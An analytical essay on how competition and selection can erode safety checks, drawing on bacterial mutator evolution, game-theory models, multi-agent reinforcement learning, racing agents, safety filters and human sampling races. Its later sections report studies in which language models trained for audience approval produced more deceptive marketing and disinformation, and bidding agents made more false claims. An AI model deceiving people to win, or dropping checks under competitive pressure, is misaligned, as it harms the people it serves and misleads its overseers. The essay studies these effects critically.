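Selection has removed a real check in the laboratory. In 1988 the biologist Richard Lenski started twelve populations of the bacterium *E. coli* from a single strain and let the bacteria compete for limited food. By 2020 the populations had passed 73,000 generations. *E. coli* checks each new copy of its DNA with a system called mismatch repair, which finds and corrects copying errors. A cell that loses this system becomes a mutator, with a much higher mutation rate.

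Maddamsetti and Grant (2020), in *Divergent Evolution of Mutation Rates and Biases in the Long-Term Evolution Experiment*, count six mutator populations out of the twelve. Five of them lost mismatch repair. In one of those five, the lineage that had lost it died out by generation 20,000, and a lineage with a fault in a gene that protects DNA from oxidative damage prevailed. The sixth population had only that other kind of fault. The loss of mismatch repair therefore persisted in four populations. Sniegowski (2017), a biologist who studied the early cases, dates the first three mutator populations to generations 2,500, 3,000 and 8,500 in lecture slides, and gives the increase in mutation rate as about a hundredfold.

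Maddamsetti and Grant attribute the spread of the broken repair genes to hitchhiking. A mutator produces more mutations of every kind. Most are useless or harmful, but occasionally one helps the cell grow. These bacteria reproduce without exchanging genes, so the cell's descendants inherit the helpful mutation and the broken repair gene together. As they take over the population, the broken gene spreads with them, although it did nothing for their growth. Any energy that cells save by not making repairs isn't the main reason the broken gene spreads.

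A rough calculation shows why this isn't a fluke. If mutators make up 1% of a population and produce helpful mutations at a hundred times the normal rate, about half of all new helpful mutations arise in them. If they make up 0.1%, the share is still about 9%. Harmful mutations, however, select against mutators. Sherer and Kuhlman (2020) explain in *Escherichia coli with a Tunable Point Mutation Rate for Evolution Experiments* that the net direction of selection depends on which effects dominate in a given environment.

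The balance can shift over time, because a population that has already made the easy improvements gains less from extra mutations while harmful ones keep occurring. In Lenski's experiment, the mutation rate later fell clearly in three of the six mutator populations and slightly in a fourth. In one of the three, an extra copy of a short repeated sequence in a repair gene had raised the rate. Copying errors add and remove such repeats fairly often, and a later error removed the extra copy, returning the mutation rate to roughly its starting level.

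Such complete reversals may be less common than partial ones. The LTEE, the experiment's own website, suggests that the mutation rate probably comes down more easily in stages. A lineage that halves its rate avoids half the harm but still produces about fifty times as many helpful mutations as one that returns to the normal rate.

Errors can also become rarer without the original check returning. In *Normal Mutation Rate Variants Arise in a Mutator (Mut S) Escherichia coli* (2013), bacteria missing part of a repair gene evolved for 1,500 generations. Some variants ended up with mutation rates more than 35 times lower, although the gene was still broken. They had apparently evolved other ways to limit DNA damage. Similarly, an operator whose agents have fewer accidents than before could be wrong to conclude that they are checking again.

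How useful mutators are depends on the conditions. *Adaptive tuning of mutation rates allows fast response to lethal stress* (2017) describes twenty bacterial lines that faced rising concentrations of alcohol for about two years. Only eight came to tolerate 7% or more, and the experimenters concluded that this tolerance depended on a raised mutation rate. But Sprouffske, Aguilar-Rodríguez and colleagues (2018) found in *High mutation rates limit evolutionary adaptation in Escherichia coli* that very high rates can hold adaptation back.

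In the racing models, checks take time, but in the bacteria, repair prevents beneficial mutations as well as harmful ones, so a lineage can benefit from losing it even when no rival is about to win. Something similar could happen to agents that change their own code. An agent that adopts changes without testing them can try more of them, and if one greatly raises profits, its operator may copy the whole agent, including its lack of testing. The operator could prevent this hitchhiking by moving the profitable change into an agent that still tests, an option the bacteria lack.

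### Checking some of the time

Selection can also make checks less frequent without eliminating them. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled players who repeatedly choose whether to cooperate and can pay to find out what their partner did. One strategy checks every round until the partner has built up a record of cooperation, then checks only a quarter of the time. Players imitated those who earned more, and when checking had a low to moderate cost, this strategy was more common than constant checking. But partners who cooperated just long enough to win trust exploited players who then checked too rarely. Similarly, a purchasing agent that looks up only every fourth seller might do well, provided that fraudsters can't predict which ones it will skip.

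### From simulated populations to software

All these models assume that a habit of checking passes from one agent to its copies. Software often satisfies this assumption better than animals do, because an operator can copy an agent's instructions and settings exactly. But the assumption holds only for checks the operator copies with the agent. If a payment service runs the seller lookup and refuses to pay without it, the lookup isn't the purchasing agent's habit, so the agent can't lose it. Selection also requires variation. An operator that runs a single version of its agent, and changes it only when the supplier releases a new model, isn't selecting among habits, though the supplier may be.

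The number of generations is a less serious obstacle than it seems. Hintze and colleagues replaced 1% of a population 500,000 times, which amounts to turning it over 5,000 times. A reseller that chose among its agents once a month would need more than 400 years to do the same. But the population that started with 99% checkers lost nearly all of them in twelve rounds, because the difference in earnings was large.

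Selection over a few short periods can disfavor checking even more than selection over many. The simulations score agents over many games, so the scores roughly reflect the expected loss from rare disasters, but a month of trading may include no disasters. In the example with three rivals, 2% of opportunities are faulty. If the loss from a fault is raised to 10,000, acting unchecked loses 102 on average, and checking is plainly better. Suppose a reseller gives twenty opportunities a month to each of twenty variants of its agent, ten that check and ten that skip. About two thirds of the variants that skip will meet no fault that month and earn 2,000 each, while those that check will earn around 1,450. The most profitable variant is almost certain to be one that skips. If the reseller compares a full year of results instead, the chance that the most profitable variant is one that skips falls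 to about 8%.

The models also leave out anyone who could intervene to restore a check. Unlike the cells in Lenski's flasks, which cannot decide to lower their mutation rate, a reseller can restore the lookup after a single bad purchase or count lookups as part of an agent's score, and a marketplace can require them of everyone. But a reseller may also drop the lookup because a rival that dropped it is growing faster. Mosleh and colleagues suppose that people copy more successful strategies over months or years, which is a plausible pace for firms copying one another's settings. Selection would then act on the operators as well as on their agents, and keeping the check in place would require a rule that binds all operators.

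None of these researchers applied selection to working software agents, so the models show how competition could remove a check but don't measure how often it has. An operator could test for this in its own agent by keeping old versions and giving each the same purchases to make. If later versions look up fewer sellers and nobody asked for that change, selection is a likely cause.

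## Agents trained to beat rivals

Selection needs a population of variants, but a single agent can also learn from its own experience to stop running a safety check. In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions, receives numerical rewards and becomes more likely to repeat the actions that led to higher rewards. In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents do this at once in a shared environment. What an agent learns about an action applies only to how its rivals behaved at the time, and their behavior changes as they learn too.

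### A game with an optional check

The usual model is a Markov game. It has a set of states, a set of actions for each agent, a rule giving the probability of each next state once everyone has acted, and a reward for each agent. Agent i adjusts its policy, which is its rule for choosing actions, to increase

Jᵢ = E[ Σ γᵗ rᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ]

where sₜ is the state at step t, aₜ the actions of all the agents, rᵢ agent i's reward, and γ a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

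While an opportunity is open, each agent can take it or check it. Taking it earns a reward of V if it is sound and loses L if it is faulty. Checking uses up a step and earns no reward. If no rival takes the opportunity during that step, the agent then knows whether it is sound. An agent therefore learns to check only if checking increases its total reward.

Take the two-agent game with payoffs of 49, 78 and 39, in which a fault costs 1,000. If the rival checks with probability q, the average payoffs are

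checking: 49q

skipping: 78q + 39(1 − q) = 39 + 39q

Skipping the check has an advantage of 39 − 10q over running it, where q is the probability that the rival checks. The advantage grows as the rival checks less often, from 29 if it always checks to 39 if it never does. Two learning agents therefore drift towards skipping from any starting point, as long as each tries it occasionally.

If a fault costs 3,000, skipping yields 19 + 19q and checking yields 30q − 19 more than that. Checking is therefore better only when q is above the 63% threshold found earlier, so the outcome depends on how often the agents check at the start. Two agents that already check nine times in ten will keep checking. Two agents that start by choosing at random check only half the time, so they learn to skip and end up with 19 each instead of the 49 each they would get if both checked. Agents that start at random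 learn to check only if a fault costs more than about 3,270.

These are averages, but an agent learns only from samples, so a short run without faults can mislead it as easily as one month's results can mislead a reseller. Some training methods also cap very large rewards and losses to keep learning stable. A cap of 1,000 on losses would turn the second case into the first, and the agents would drop the check wherever they started.

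### Scoring agents against each other

The agents so far have had an absolute reward, their own profit. A relative reward, such as an agent's profit minus its rival's, changes the result. With a fault cost of 3,000, an agent that skips against a rival that checks scores 38 and the rival scores −38. If both do the same thing, both score zero. Skipping therefore scores 38 more than checking, whatever the rival does. Each agent still earns 30 less when both skip than when both check, but this doesn't affect their scores because the difference in profit is zero either way. Mutual checking becomes stable only when a fault costs more than 4,900, twice the threshold for agents rewarded on their own profit.

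An operator that trains agents to climb a leaderboard is using a relative reward, perhaps without having thought about it. Naboulsi (2026), in *How Much Due Diligence Before You Bid?*, similarly warns that in simulated takeover auctions, subtracting the opponent's profit from a bidder's own gives the bidder a motive to make the opponent worse off, so the equilibrium is no longer that of the original auction. Naboulsi uses the relative score to compare learning algorithms, but uses each bidder's own profit to work out how much information a bidder should buy.

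### Paying for information

Recent experiments with competing learners resemble this game in several ways, but none measures how often a trained agent runs an optional check both when it has a rival and when it doesn't.

Naboulsi's auction has the most similar decision. Two bidders compete for a company that is worth the same to both, but neither knows its value. Each can buy noisy estimates of the value, called signals, before submitting a sealed bid. The winner is likely to be the bidder who overestimated, so better information protects against overpaying. If the rival's information stays the same, a bidder's profit falls from 0.93 in the game's units with a perfect signal to 0.30 with a useless one. Even so, the best number of signals to buy is limited, and it falls as their price rises. When both bidders choose how many to buy, the best number is lower than a calculation for one bidder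 would suggest.

That last result fits the idea that competition discourages checking, but Naboulsi computed it from the equilibrium, and no trained agent decided how many signals to buy. The bids are also simultaneous, so a bidder loses nothing by taking longer over its research. Competition here reduces the amount of money worth spending on information, but it doesn't pressure bidders to act before their rivals.

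*Market efficiency, informational asymmetry and pseudo-collusion of adaptively learning agents* (Pastushkov, 2024) simulates a market in which 100 traders decide for themselves each period whether to pay for a signal that reveals the next payoff of a risky asset, and what share of their wealth to invest in it. Each trader learns by trial and error which of ten combinations of these choices pays best. Pastushkov compares strategic traders, who can hold back to influence the price, with purely competitive ones. Prices in the market with strategic traders are less accurate when information is cheap, but can be more accurate when it is expensive. Because traders have rivals in both markets, the comparison can't isolate the effect of having rivals.

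Training can reduce how much an agent checks even when it has no rival. *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play* (2026) describes a task in which a language model pays to inspect candidates before choosing one. The untrained model inspected all 14, spent 134 and finished with −40.71. The trained model stopped after eight, when further inspections were no longer worth their price. It spent 27, chose the same candidate and finished with 66.29. In another task, the untrained model bought too early and ran short of money, while the trained one examined all eight items before committing. These are single illustrative runs, but they show why less checking after training isn't by itself a sign of competitive pressure.

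Competition can also reward agents for gathering information about their opponents before acting. *Online Competitive Information Gathering for Partially Observable Trajectory Games* (2025) simulated games such as tag, in which players could plan their movements to learn more about the other side. Players who did this got better results in every case except the evader in hide-and-seek. However, they calculated their plans rather than learning them from reward, and the information helped them win, whereas a lookup in a seller database mostly helps an agent avoid a loss.

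### Putting a price on crashes

Racing has the longest record of trained agents that must be fast without doing damage. Gran Turismo Sophy, which Sony AI presented in 2022, beat champion human players in a racing video game. *Automated Reward Design for Gran Turismo* (2025) lists the components of its reward. Sophy gained reward for progress along the track and for overtaking, and lost reward when a rival overtook it, so part of its reward depended on how it did relative to rivals. It also received a penalty for any collision with another car, and a further penalty that depended on an estimate of who was at fault. Sophy's designers evidently didn't rely on the rewards for progress and overtaking to prevent collisions.

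A later agent shows that we can learn little about how an agent races from whether it wins. *A Champion-level Vision-based Reinforcement Learning Agent for Competitive Racing in Gran Turismo* (2025) reports results about as good as Sophy's, but with more time in contact with other cars than either Sophy or a human champion. This is at least partly because Sophy received its opponents' precise positions. The newer agent's designers did consider collisions when choosing which trained version to race, and picked one with less contact than the worst human performance they had observed.

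In *Superhuman Safe and Agile Racing through Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Geles, Bauersfeld and colleagues (2026) trained racing drones with a reward for progress, a small reward for rank, and penalties for crashing or flying too close to others. Some drones trained alone, while others trained against earlier versions of themselves and a varied set of opponents. In simulated races with up to eight drones, those trained against rivals crashed 23.30% of the time on average, compared with 77.99% for those trained alone.

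Competition in training thus made the drones safer, but probably not because it affected their checks. A drone trained alone had never encountered another drone and couldn't take one into account, so in races it flew the same line as the others and crashed into them. A purchasing agent seldom has to avoid its rivals in this way.

More worryingly, drones trained alone took the largest share of first places in 64,000 simulated four-drone races, even though they failed to finish most of the time. Geles and colleagues acknowledge that this higher win rate may outweigh the crashes if only first place counts. An operator that kept the drones that won most often could therefore end up with the reckless ones. The drones trained against rivals do better under any scoring that rewards finishing consistently.

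A trained agent's rewards may affect whether it takes more risks when a rival is close. Geles and colleagues' drones kept similar safety margins whether they were ahead or behind. Their human opponent, a five-time Swiss champion, completed every solo trial but averaged only 53% of the distance in five races against a single drone. The drone in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing* (2025), which learned from sparse rewards for competing, behaved more like the human. It reached 9.9 metres per second against an active rival and 8.7 after the rival had crashed, and it passed the final gate at 8.3 and 5.4 metres per second respectively.

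Few experiments compare the same trained agent with and without live competition, as this one does. It measures speed, and slowing down is sensible when there is nobody left to beat. But it shows that an agent can learn to take more risk when a rival is present than when it is alone, so an operator who tested it alone would see only its more careful behavior.

### Constraints and filters

A penalty can be outweighed by a large enough prize, so some researchers use constraints instead. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) describes the constrained Markov game, in which each agent has costs as well as rewards. The agent maximises its reward subject to

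E[ Σ γᵗ cᵢ(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ dᵢ

where cᵢ is the cost of an action and dᵢ the agent's budget. If every unchecked purchase has a cost of 1 and the budget is zero, the agent has to check each time. With a larger budget it can skip some checks, and it would do best to skip them where rivals are fastest. Some of the work on such games leaves rivalry out altogether. In *Scalable Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent System* (2025), for instance, all agents share one reward, so none of them can gain at another's expense.

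In *Turning Safety into Competence*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2026) study a touchdown game between two four-legged robots on a small field. A robot loses at once if it falls, leaves the field or causes a collision. The researchers first train a safety filter, a program that checks each proposed movement against a worst-case opponent and corrects the unsafe ones. The robot then learns to play with the filter on, and the filter stays on during matches.

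Wu and colleagues also trained robots by four other methods and had them play both as they were and with the filter added afterwards. In the version of the game with an attacker and a defender, the results were:

| How the robot trained | Wins without filter | Wins with filter | Safe games without filter | Safe games with filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A violation ended the practice game | 68.1% | 46.0% | 69.7% | 69.1% |
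| Fixed penalty for violations | 51.4% | 41.6% | 68.9% | 76.6% |
| Penalty that adapts to a violation budget | 63.0% | 49.5% | 67.6% | 75.7% |
| Violation budget enforced at each update | 22.3% | 30.6% | 46.9% | 71.4% |
| With the filter on | Not tested | 77.5% | Not tested | 87.9% |

Adding the filter to the four robots that had trained without it lowered the win rates of three of them by between 10 and 22 percentage points. An operator who cared only about winning would have switched it off. The robot that had trained with the filter won most often and was the safest. According to Wu and colleagues, the others played worse because they kept proposing unsafe movements that the filter had to correct. The pattern is weaker in the symmetric game, where both robots try to score. In that game, the filter changed the other robots' win rates by at most 7.4 points, mostly raising them, while the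 robot that had trained with it won 76.5% of its games and played 90.0% of them safely.

So some of the competitive disadvantage of a check may come from adding it after training. A purchasing agent trained without the seller lookup might plan badly around the delay, whereas one trained with it might start the lookup earlier or favour sellers it had already cleared. Conditions in the robot tournament favoured checks more than most markets do. A violation lost the game, so the robot bore the consequences itself, and the filter ran on board, fast enough to keep up with 50 decisions a second. The robots also couldn't choose to skip the filter. No robot trained with the filter and then played without it, so the tournament didn't test whether dropping the check gave an advantage.

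Wu and colleagues prove that a perfect filter, which blocks only unsafe movements, leaves a player with no weakness that a safe opponent could exploit, because it removes nothing that a safe player would have used. The proof doesn't cover opponents that play unsafely, but the filtered robot also held up well against them in the symmetric tournament. The strongest of these opponents won 11 percentage points more games against it than it lost, compared with 54 to 75 points for the strongest opponents of the other robots.

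### Language models that compete for an audience

*Moloch's Bargain*, by Batu El and James Zou, is the best-known experiment on training language models to win in a market. A model wrote sales pitches for products from Amazon, campaign statements for real candidates, or social media posts about news articles. For each item, it produced two versions, along with its reasoning. Another language model played twenty people with different biographies, who each said what they thought of both versions and chose one.

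El and Zou trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, in two ways. In rejection fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate the version of a message that most of the audience preferred. Text feedback adds a second task, predicting what each member of the audience thought of the two versions. They then used GPT-4o to look for harmful content in messages about items that hadn't appeared in training.

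The headline results pair a 6.3% increase in sales with 14.0% more deceptive marketing. In the elections, a 4.9% gain in vote share came with 22.3% more disinformation and 12.5% more populist rhetoric. On social media, 7.5% more engagement came with 188.6% more disinformation and 16.3% more encouragement of harmful behaviour. The gains are percentage points above an even split in contests with the untrained model, so "6.3%" means that the trained model won about 56.3% of the time. The harms are relative increases, some of them from a very low base. And only the social media figures all belong to the same trained model. Matching each gain to its own harm gives a more modest picture:

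| Harm | Model and training | Gain over an even split | Harmful messages before | Harmful messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, rejection fine-tuning | 6.3 points | 2.28% | 2.41% |
| Misrepresentation in sales | Llama, text feedback | 5.9 points | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Election disinformation | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 5.70% | 6.97% |
| Populism in elections | Qwen, rejection fine-tuning | 2.4 points | 26.69% | 30.01% |
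| Election disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 4.9 points | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media disinformation | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Encouragement of harm on social media | Qwen, text feedback | 7.5 points | 1.60% | 1.86% |
| Social media disinformation | Llama, text feedback | 2.4 points | 7.78% | 5.53% |

The 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing amounts to about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. Disinformation on social media rose much more for Qwen, from about 17 posts per thousand to 48, but fell for Llama. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with demographic profiles, misrepresentation and populism still rose, but election disinformation didn't change on average and encouragement of harm fell slightly. The gains themselves seem real, since human raters preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions to the untrained model's in 520 of 925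 comparisons.

The experiment measures harmful output, not skipped checks. In one example, the trained model describes a watch case as silicone, although the product description never mentions silicone. Comparing the pitch with the description would have caught this, but the model had no separate step for doing so, and nobody checked whether it made such comparisons in its reasoning before training and stopped afterwards. The results also can't separate the effect of competition from the effect of training for audience approval. El and Zou compare trained models with untrained ones, and a model trained on audience ratings of single messages, with no rival, might have picked up the same habits.

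Ying, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Evolving Deception*, let language models adapt without changing their weights. Two agents bid for a client's contract, and afterwards each can rewrite its own strategy in the light of what happened. When the instructions allowed deception, one model, Qwen3-Max, raised its win rate from 12% to 56% after rewriting its strategy, and made more false claims. Deception was already common before any rewriting. In single bids, all six models made at least one false claim in 84% or more of sessions even when the instructions didn't mention deception. The outcome is again what agents told others, and an agent that lies about its abilities may have checked them perfectly well. (Agents whose training on their own output weakens their safety are a separate problem.)

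### Four agents and a tweet

*LCO* (Wan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a method of the same name for stopping agents from becoming more harmful as they try to improve a score. The paper includes a test with a single-agent version and a competitive version. In the single-agent version, a language model repeatedly revises a tweet to attract more engagement. In the competitive version, four copies of the model each write a tweet, another model picks the most engaging one, and all four use it as the starting point for the next round. This continues for ten rounds, with no training.

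In 68.88% of tweet sequences from unprotected GPT-4 agents in competition, toxicity, as scored by an automatic tool, tended to rise from round to round. This is not the share of tweets that were toxic. A sequence counts even if its toxicity rises only slightly from near zero, and about half of all sequences would count if scores moved at random.

Wan and colleagues interpret the figure as evidence that competition strongly reinforces harm. Their single-agent test doesn't support that reading, because a GPT-4 agent working alone scored higher, at 76.00%. GPT-3.5 also scored lower in competition, at 50.00% against 54.54%. These gaps are too small to show that competition makes tweets milder. If each GPT-4 figure is based on about fifty sequences, as the percentages suggest, a seven-point difference could easily be chance. The competition was also weak, since an agent whose tweet lost faced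 no penalty and received the winning tweet to work from.

This test, too, measures harmful output rather than skipped checks, although LCO includes a check. Before the agent acts, LCO has a model list safety rules for the task, produces several candidate actions and selects among them for safety and usefulness. With LCO, toxicity rose in only 26.08% of GPT-4's competitive sequences. In separate tool-use tasks, a version of LCO that started from three candidates cut unsafe behaviour from 18.84% to 4.35%, but raised the average delay from 2.56 to 9.30 seconds. The tweet contest waited for all four agents in every round, so the delay put no agent at a disadvantage. If the first good tweet had won the round, an agent running LCO would have been several seconds behind rivals without it.

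## Race experiments with people and language models

Psychologists have run experiments that come close to the decisive test, comparing people who work alone with people who have a rival. The main experiment with language models uses a different game, a race between AI developers in which every player has a rival and none has an actual check to run.

### Drawing from urns

*Rivals in the dark* (Phillips, Hertwig and colleagues, 2014) introduced a game with two players and two urns. Each urn pays out different sums with probabilities that the players don't know. In every round, each player draws a sum from one urn, just to see what it contains, and then decides whether to draw again or stop. The first to stop picks an urn to keep, and the other player gets the remaining one. An extra draw is much like a seller lookup, because its main drawback is the chance that the rival acts first.

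*Decisions from experience* (Frey, 2020) summarizes results in which people drew a median of 18 times before choosing an urn when they played alone, but only once, the minimum allowed, when they had a rival. Players who chose first got the better urn in 58% of games, so a single draw was slightly better than guessing.

In simulations, Phillips and colleagues found that drawing so little makes sense when a player expects the rival to choose quickly or has no idea how long the rival will take. Simulated agents that evolved under extreme competition also settled on one draw. But a player who knew that the rival would draw ten times should draw nine.

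But a rival also slows the game down, because players who move in step have to wait for each other. Impatience might explain some of the drop from 18 draws to one. Markant, Phillips and colleagues dealt with this in *To act fast or to bide time?* by pairing everyone. In both conditions, partners waited for each other and saw each other's choices. In the competitive condition, a player who chose an urn took it away from the partner, while in the independent condition both could have the same urn.

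They also told the players how the urns worked. Each urn had a common outcome, which came up 80% of the time and was worth between −20 and 20 points, and a rare one, which came up 20% of the time and was worth between −200 and 200. The rare outcome usually determined which urn was better. Markant and colleagues calculated that an ideal player picks the better urn 59% of the time after seeing only one common outcome, and 81% of the time after seeing only one rare outcome.

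The 42 independent pairs drew an average of 5.1 times per game, and the 42 competitive pairs drew 2.1 times. Two draws miss both rare outcomes 64% of the time and five draws miss them 33% of the time, so the difference should matter. In the experiment, competitive players saw no rare outcome in 65% of games, compared with 40% for independent players. The first chooser in a competitive pair got the better urn 68% of the time, compared with 78% for independent players. That gap wasn't statistically significant across all games, though competitive players chose worse as the games went on.

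### Learning to hurry

In the first of the eight games, the player who stopped first had drawn about as many times in competitive pairs as in independent pairs. After that, draws fell in competitive pairs and rose slightly in independent pairs.

Losing to the partner seems to have changed people's behaviour. The odds that the number of draws had fallen in the second game were 3.4 times as high when the player who stopped first in that game had been too slow in the first game as when the same player stopped first in both. Markant and colleagues describe a "race to the bottom", in which a player who has just lost expects a quick rival next time and stops sooner, which gives the rival the same reason to hurry.

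A second study tested whether players would slow down if they saw what they lost by rushing. After each game, some players saw the value of their own urn, and others saw the value of both urns. Neither group drew more than players who saw neither value. An operator who reads reports of bad purchases alongside reports of lost deals may likewise react mainly to the lost deals.

The same study varied the level of competition. Players averaged 2.4 to 2.8 draws when two of them competed for four urns, and 1.5 to 1.8 when they competed for two. In a third study, players averaged 2.7 draws when only one of four urns was worth having and 2.3 when three were, perhaps because they expected their rival to take longer to find the single good one. Draws did not decline over the games in that study, and losing to the rival had no detectable effect, so competition doesn't always lead players to draw less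 and less.

Markant and colleagues fitted several statistical models to the players' choices to find out how they decided when to stop. In the best model, the player compares the value of choosing now with the value of one more draw, allowing for the chance that the rival stops first. This is close to the break-even rule. In the first two studies, players seemed to assign a higher chance to the rival stopping in the last four games than in the first four.

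These experiments lack the third arm of the decisive test, in which the urns would vanish at random and players would have no rival. If the best-fitting model is right, players in that arm would have hurried too.

### When rare events matter

Frey's own experiment was a registered report, so the journal reviewed the design and predictions before the data came in. It had 277 participants and three environments. In the one Frey calls kind, the urns had no extreme outcomes, and the better urn was worth 2 points more on average. In the moderately and extremely wicked environments, one urn in each pair occasionally gave an extreme result, and the better urn was worth 40 points more on average. A few draws in these environments usually make the worse urn look better.

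| Experiment | Draws alone | Draws against a rival | Better urn chosen alone | Better urn chosen by the first to stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markant and colleagues, first study | 5.1 | 2.1 | 78% | 68% |
| Frey, kind | 13.7 | About 4 | 90% | 83% |
| Frey, moderately wicked | 14.8 | About 4 | 89% | 74% |
| Frey, extremely wicked | 14.3 | About 4 | 74% | 62% |

(In the first row, "alone" means with a partner who couldn't take the urn.)

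Having a rival reduced accuracy by 7 percentage points in the kind environment and by 15 and 12 percentage points in the wicked ones. The gap between the environments is much larger in payoffs, because a mistake in a wicked environment loses twenty times as many points. Multiplying each drop in accuracy by the points at stake gives the first chooser an expected loss of about 0.14 points in the kind environment and 6.0 and 4.8 points in the wicked ones.

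People drew about equally often in all three environments, and competition reduced the number of draws by roughly the same amount in each. They drew too many times where two draws were enough and too few where rare outcomes mattered. A purchasing agent that behaved this way would drop lookups on unknown sellers of expensive goods as readily as on familiar sellers of cheap ones.

Competition made people worse at using the evidence they had, as well as reducing how much they gathered, so fewer draws explain only part of the damage. In the extremely wicked environment, players with a rival chose the urn that had looked better in their own draws 78% of the time, compared with about 90% for people playing alone.

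Frey doesn't regard all of this haste as irrational. Because waiting for a partner slowed each draw, most of the competing players stopped near the point that gave the most reward per unit of time, which is reasonable if they valued their time. Players without a rival went well past that point. The players rated the importance of choosing before the rival at 70 out of 100, although most said getting the better urn mattered more.

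People who learn about options by sampling them often act as if rare outcomes didn't exist, because they stop sampling before they see one. Phillips (2014), in *Adaptive Information Search and Judgment Strategies in Solitary and Competitive Tasks*, gives the example of residents near Vesuvius who have never seen an eruption and refuse to move. If one seller in 50 is a fraud, a buyer who makes four purchases has a 92% chance of meeting no fraud, and even a buyer who makes 14 has a 75% chance. Past dealings are therefore a poor substitute for looking the seller up.

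### When haste costs both players

In the two-urn game, one player always ends up with the better urn, so whatever the first chooser loses by rushing, the second gains. Most markets don't work this way. For example, when a purchasing agent pays a fraudster, none of its rivals gets the money.

*Competition for novelty reduces information sampling in a research game* (Tiokhin and Derex, 2019) used a task in which mistakes benefit nobody. Students saw a grid of 25 covered tiles and had to guess whether more of them were yellow or blue. They could uncover one tile per second. They gained a point for a correct guess and lost a point for a wrong one. Students in the competitive condition played against the recorded performance of an earlier participant and got nothing for a grid if that participant had already guessed correctly.

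Students with a rival uncovered fewer tiles and guessed less accurately than students without one. The students without a rival also had a reason to hurry, because they had twenty minutes to complete as many grids as they could, and each extra tile left less time for the next grid. Students with a rival had no time limit and played until they had finished the same grids as their opponent. The rival therefore made people hurry more than an ordinary time limit did.

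A rival could also make people work harder and check faster, rather than check less. Tiokhin and Derex tested this in a version of the experiment where students had to solve an arithmetic problem before uncovering each tile. They found no evidence that students with a rival solved the problems faster, though the result was too uncertain to rule it out. A software agent has more ways to speed up a check, such as running several lookups at once, so it may be able to avoid a trade-off between speed and checking that people couldn't.

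Language models could play either game with little adaptation. The program would count every draw or tile, and the same model could play alone and against a rival.

### A race with Safe and Unsafe moves

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, is about a different decision. Two players each run a company that is developing a technology. In every round, both choose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. A Safe move takes a company one step forward and an Unsafe move takes it 1.5 steps. Each round also pays a small amount, with the player's own payoff given here:

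| | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Player plays Safe | 1 | 0.6 |
| Player plays Unsafe | 2.4 | 2 |

The race lasts at least five rounds. After the fifth round and each later one, it ends with probability 0.2, so it lasts nine rounds on average. The player who is ahead at the end wins a prize of 100, worth £2 in real money, and players who tie get 50 each.

Only a player who wins or ties risks a setback, which wipes out everything that player earned in the race, including the prize. The chance of a setback is the share of rounds in which the player chose Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group.

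Suppose one player always chooses Unsafe, the other always chooses Safe, and the race lasts nine rounds. The Unsafe player finishes 4.5 steps ahead, having earned 9 × 2.4 = 21.6 from the rounds and 100 from the prize. With every move Unsafe, the chance of a setback equals the maximum risk, so the expected payoff is

121.6 × (1 − maximum risk)

This comes to about 109 at a maximum risk of 10% and about 12 at 90%. The Safe player gets 9 × 0.6 = 5.4 in either case. The other pairings can be worked out in the same way:

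| Maximum risk | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Each player if both are always Safe | Each player if both are always Unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 109.4 | 59 | 61.2 |
| 60% | 48.6 | 59 | 27.2 |
| 90% | 12.2 | 59 | 6.8 |

When players must stick to one kind of move, the race resembles the earlier game with two purchasing agents. Below a maximum risk of about 51%, Unsafe is better whatever the rival does. Between 51% and 92%, each player does best by copying the other, so the outcome is stable if both play Safe or both play Unsafe. At 60% and 90%, players do far better when both play Safe than when both play Unsafe, but a player whose rival is certain to play Unsafe still does better by playing Unsafe too.

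Players can also mix Safe and Unsafe moves, which changes the incentives a good deal. Against a rival who always plays Safe, a single Unsafe move wins by half a step. With a maximum risk of 90%, that move carries a setback risk of only 10% over nine rounds, and the expected payoff is about 99, compared with 59 for playing Safe throughout. Coming second can also be better than winning. If both players always choose Unsafe, except that one starts with a Safe move, that player finishes half a step behind and keeps 16.6, while the winner has an expected payoff of 11.8.

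### What people did in the race

Fernández Domingos and Han recruited players online and analysed the choices of 338 of them. The results supported neither of the main hypotheses they had registered in advance. People didn't play Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90% than when it was 60%. The experimenters also measured each person's willingness to take risks beforehand, using a choice between gambles, but it didn't predict how often that person played Unsafe.

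From the second round on, people chose Unsafe 56% of the time at both of those risk levels. After seeing this, the researchers added a group with a maximum risk of 10%, who chose Unsafe 64% of the time. That difference is statistically significant but small for a change that raises the payoff from constant Unsafe play ninefold. In their evolutionary model with strong selection, nearly everyone plays Unsafe at 10% and 60%, and almost nobody does at 90%. To match the human data, the researchers had to make selection very weak and add a lot of random variation.

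The better-known findings come from an exploratory analysis, in which the researchers looked for patterns after the fact. People's odds of choosing Unsafe were 1.8 to 2.4 times as high if the rival had just done so, depending on the statistical model. The regression planned in advance, which accounts for general differences between pairs, gives a weaker association, with odds about 1.3 times as high, and falls just short of statistical significance. Fernández Domingos and Han point out that players often copy each other in repeated games that aren't races, too.

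The evidence that players who fall behind play Unsafe more often is less robust than the paper's title suggests. After a round in which both players chose Safe, each step of lead was associated with about a quarter lower odds of playing Unsafe. This association was barely significant in one version of the analysis and not significant in another. After a round in which the player chose Unsafe and the rival chose Safe, a larger lead was associated with higher odds of playing Unsafe. In the simpler models, which average over these situations, players who were ahead were, if anything, slightly more likely to play Unsafe.

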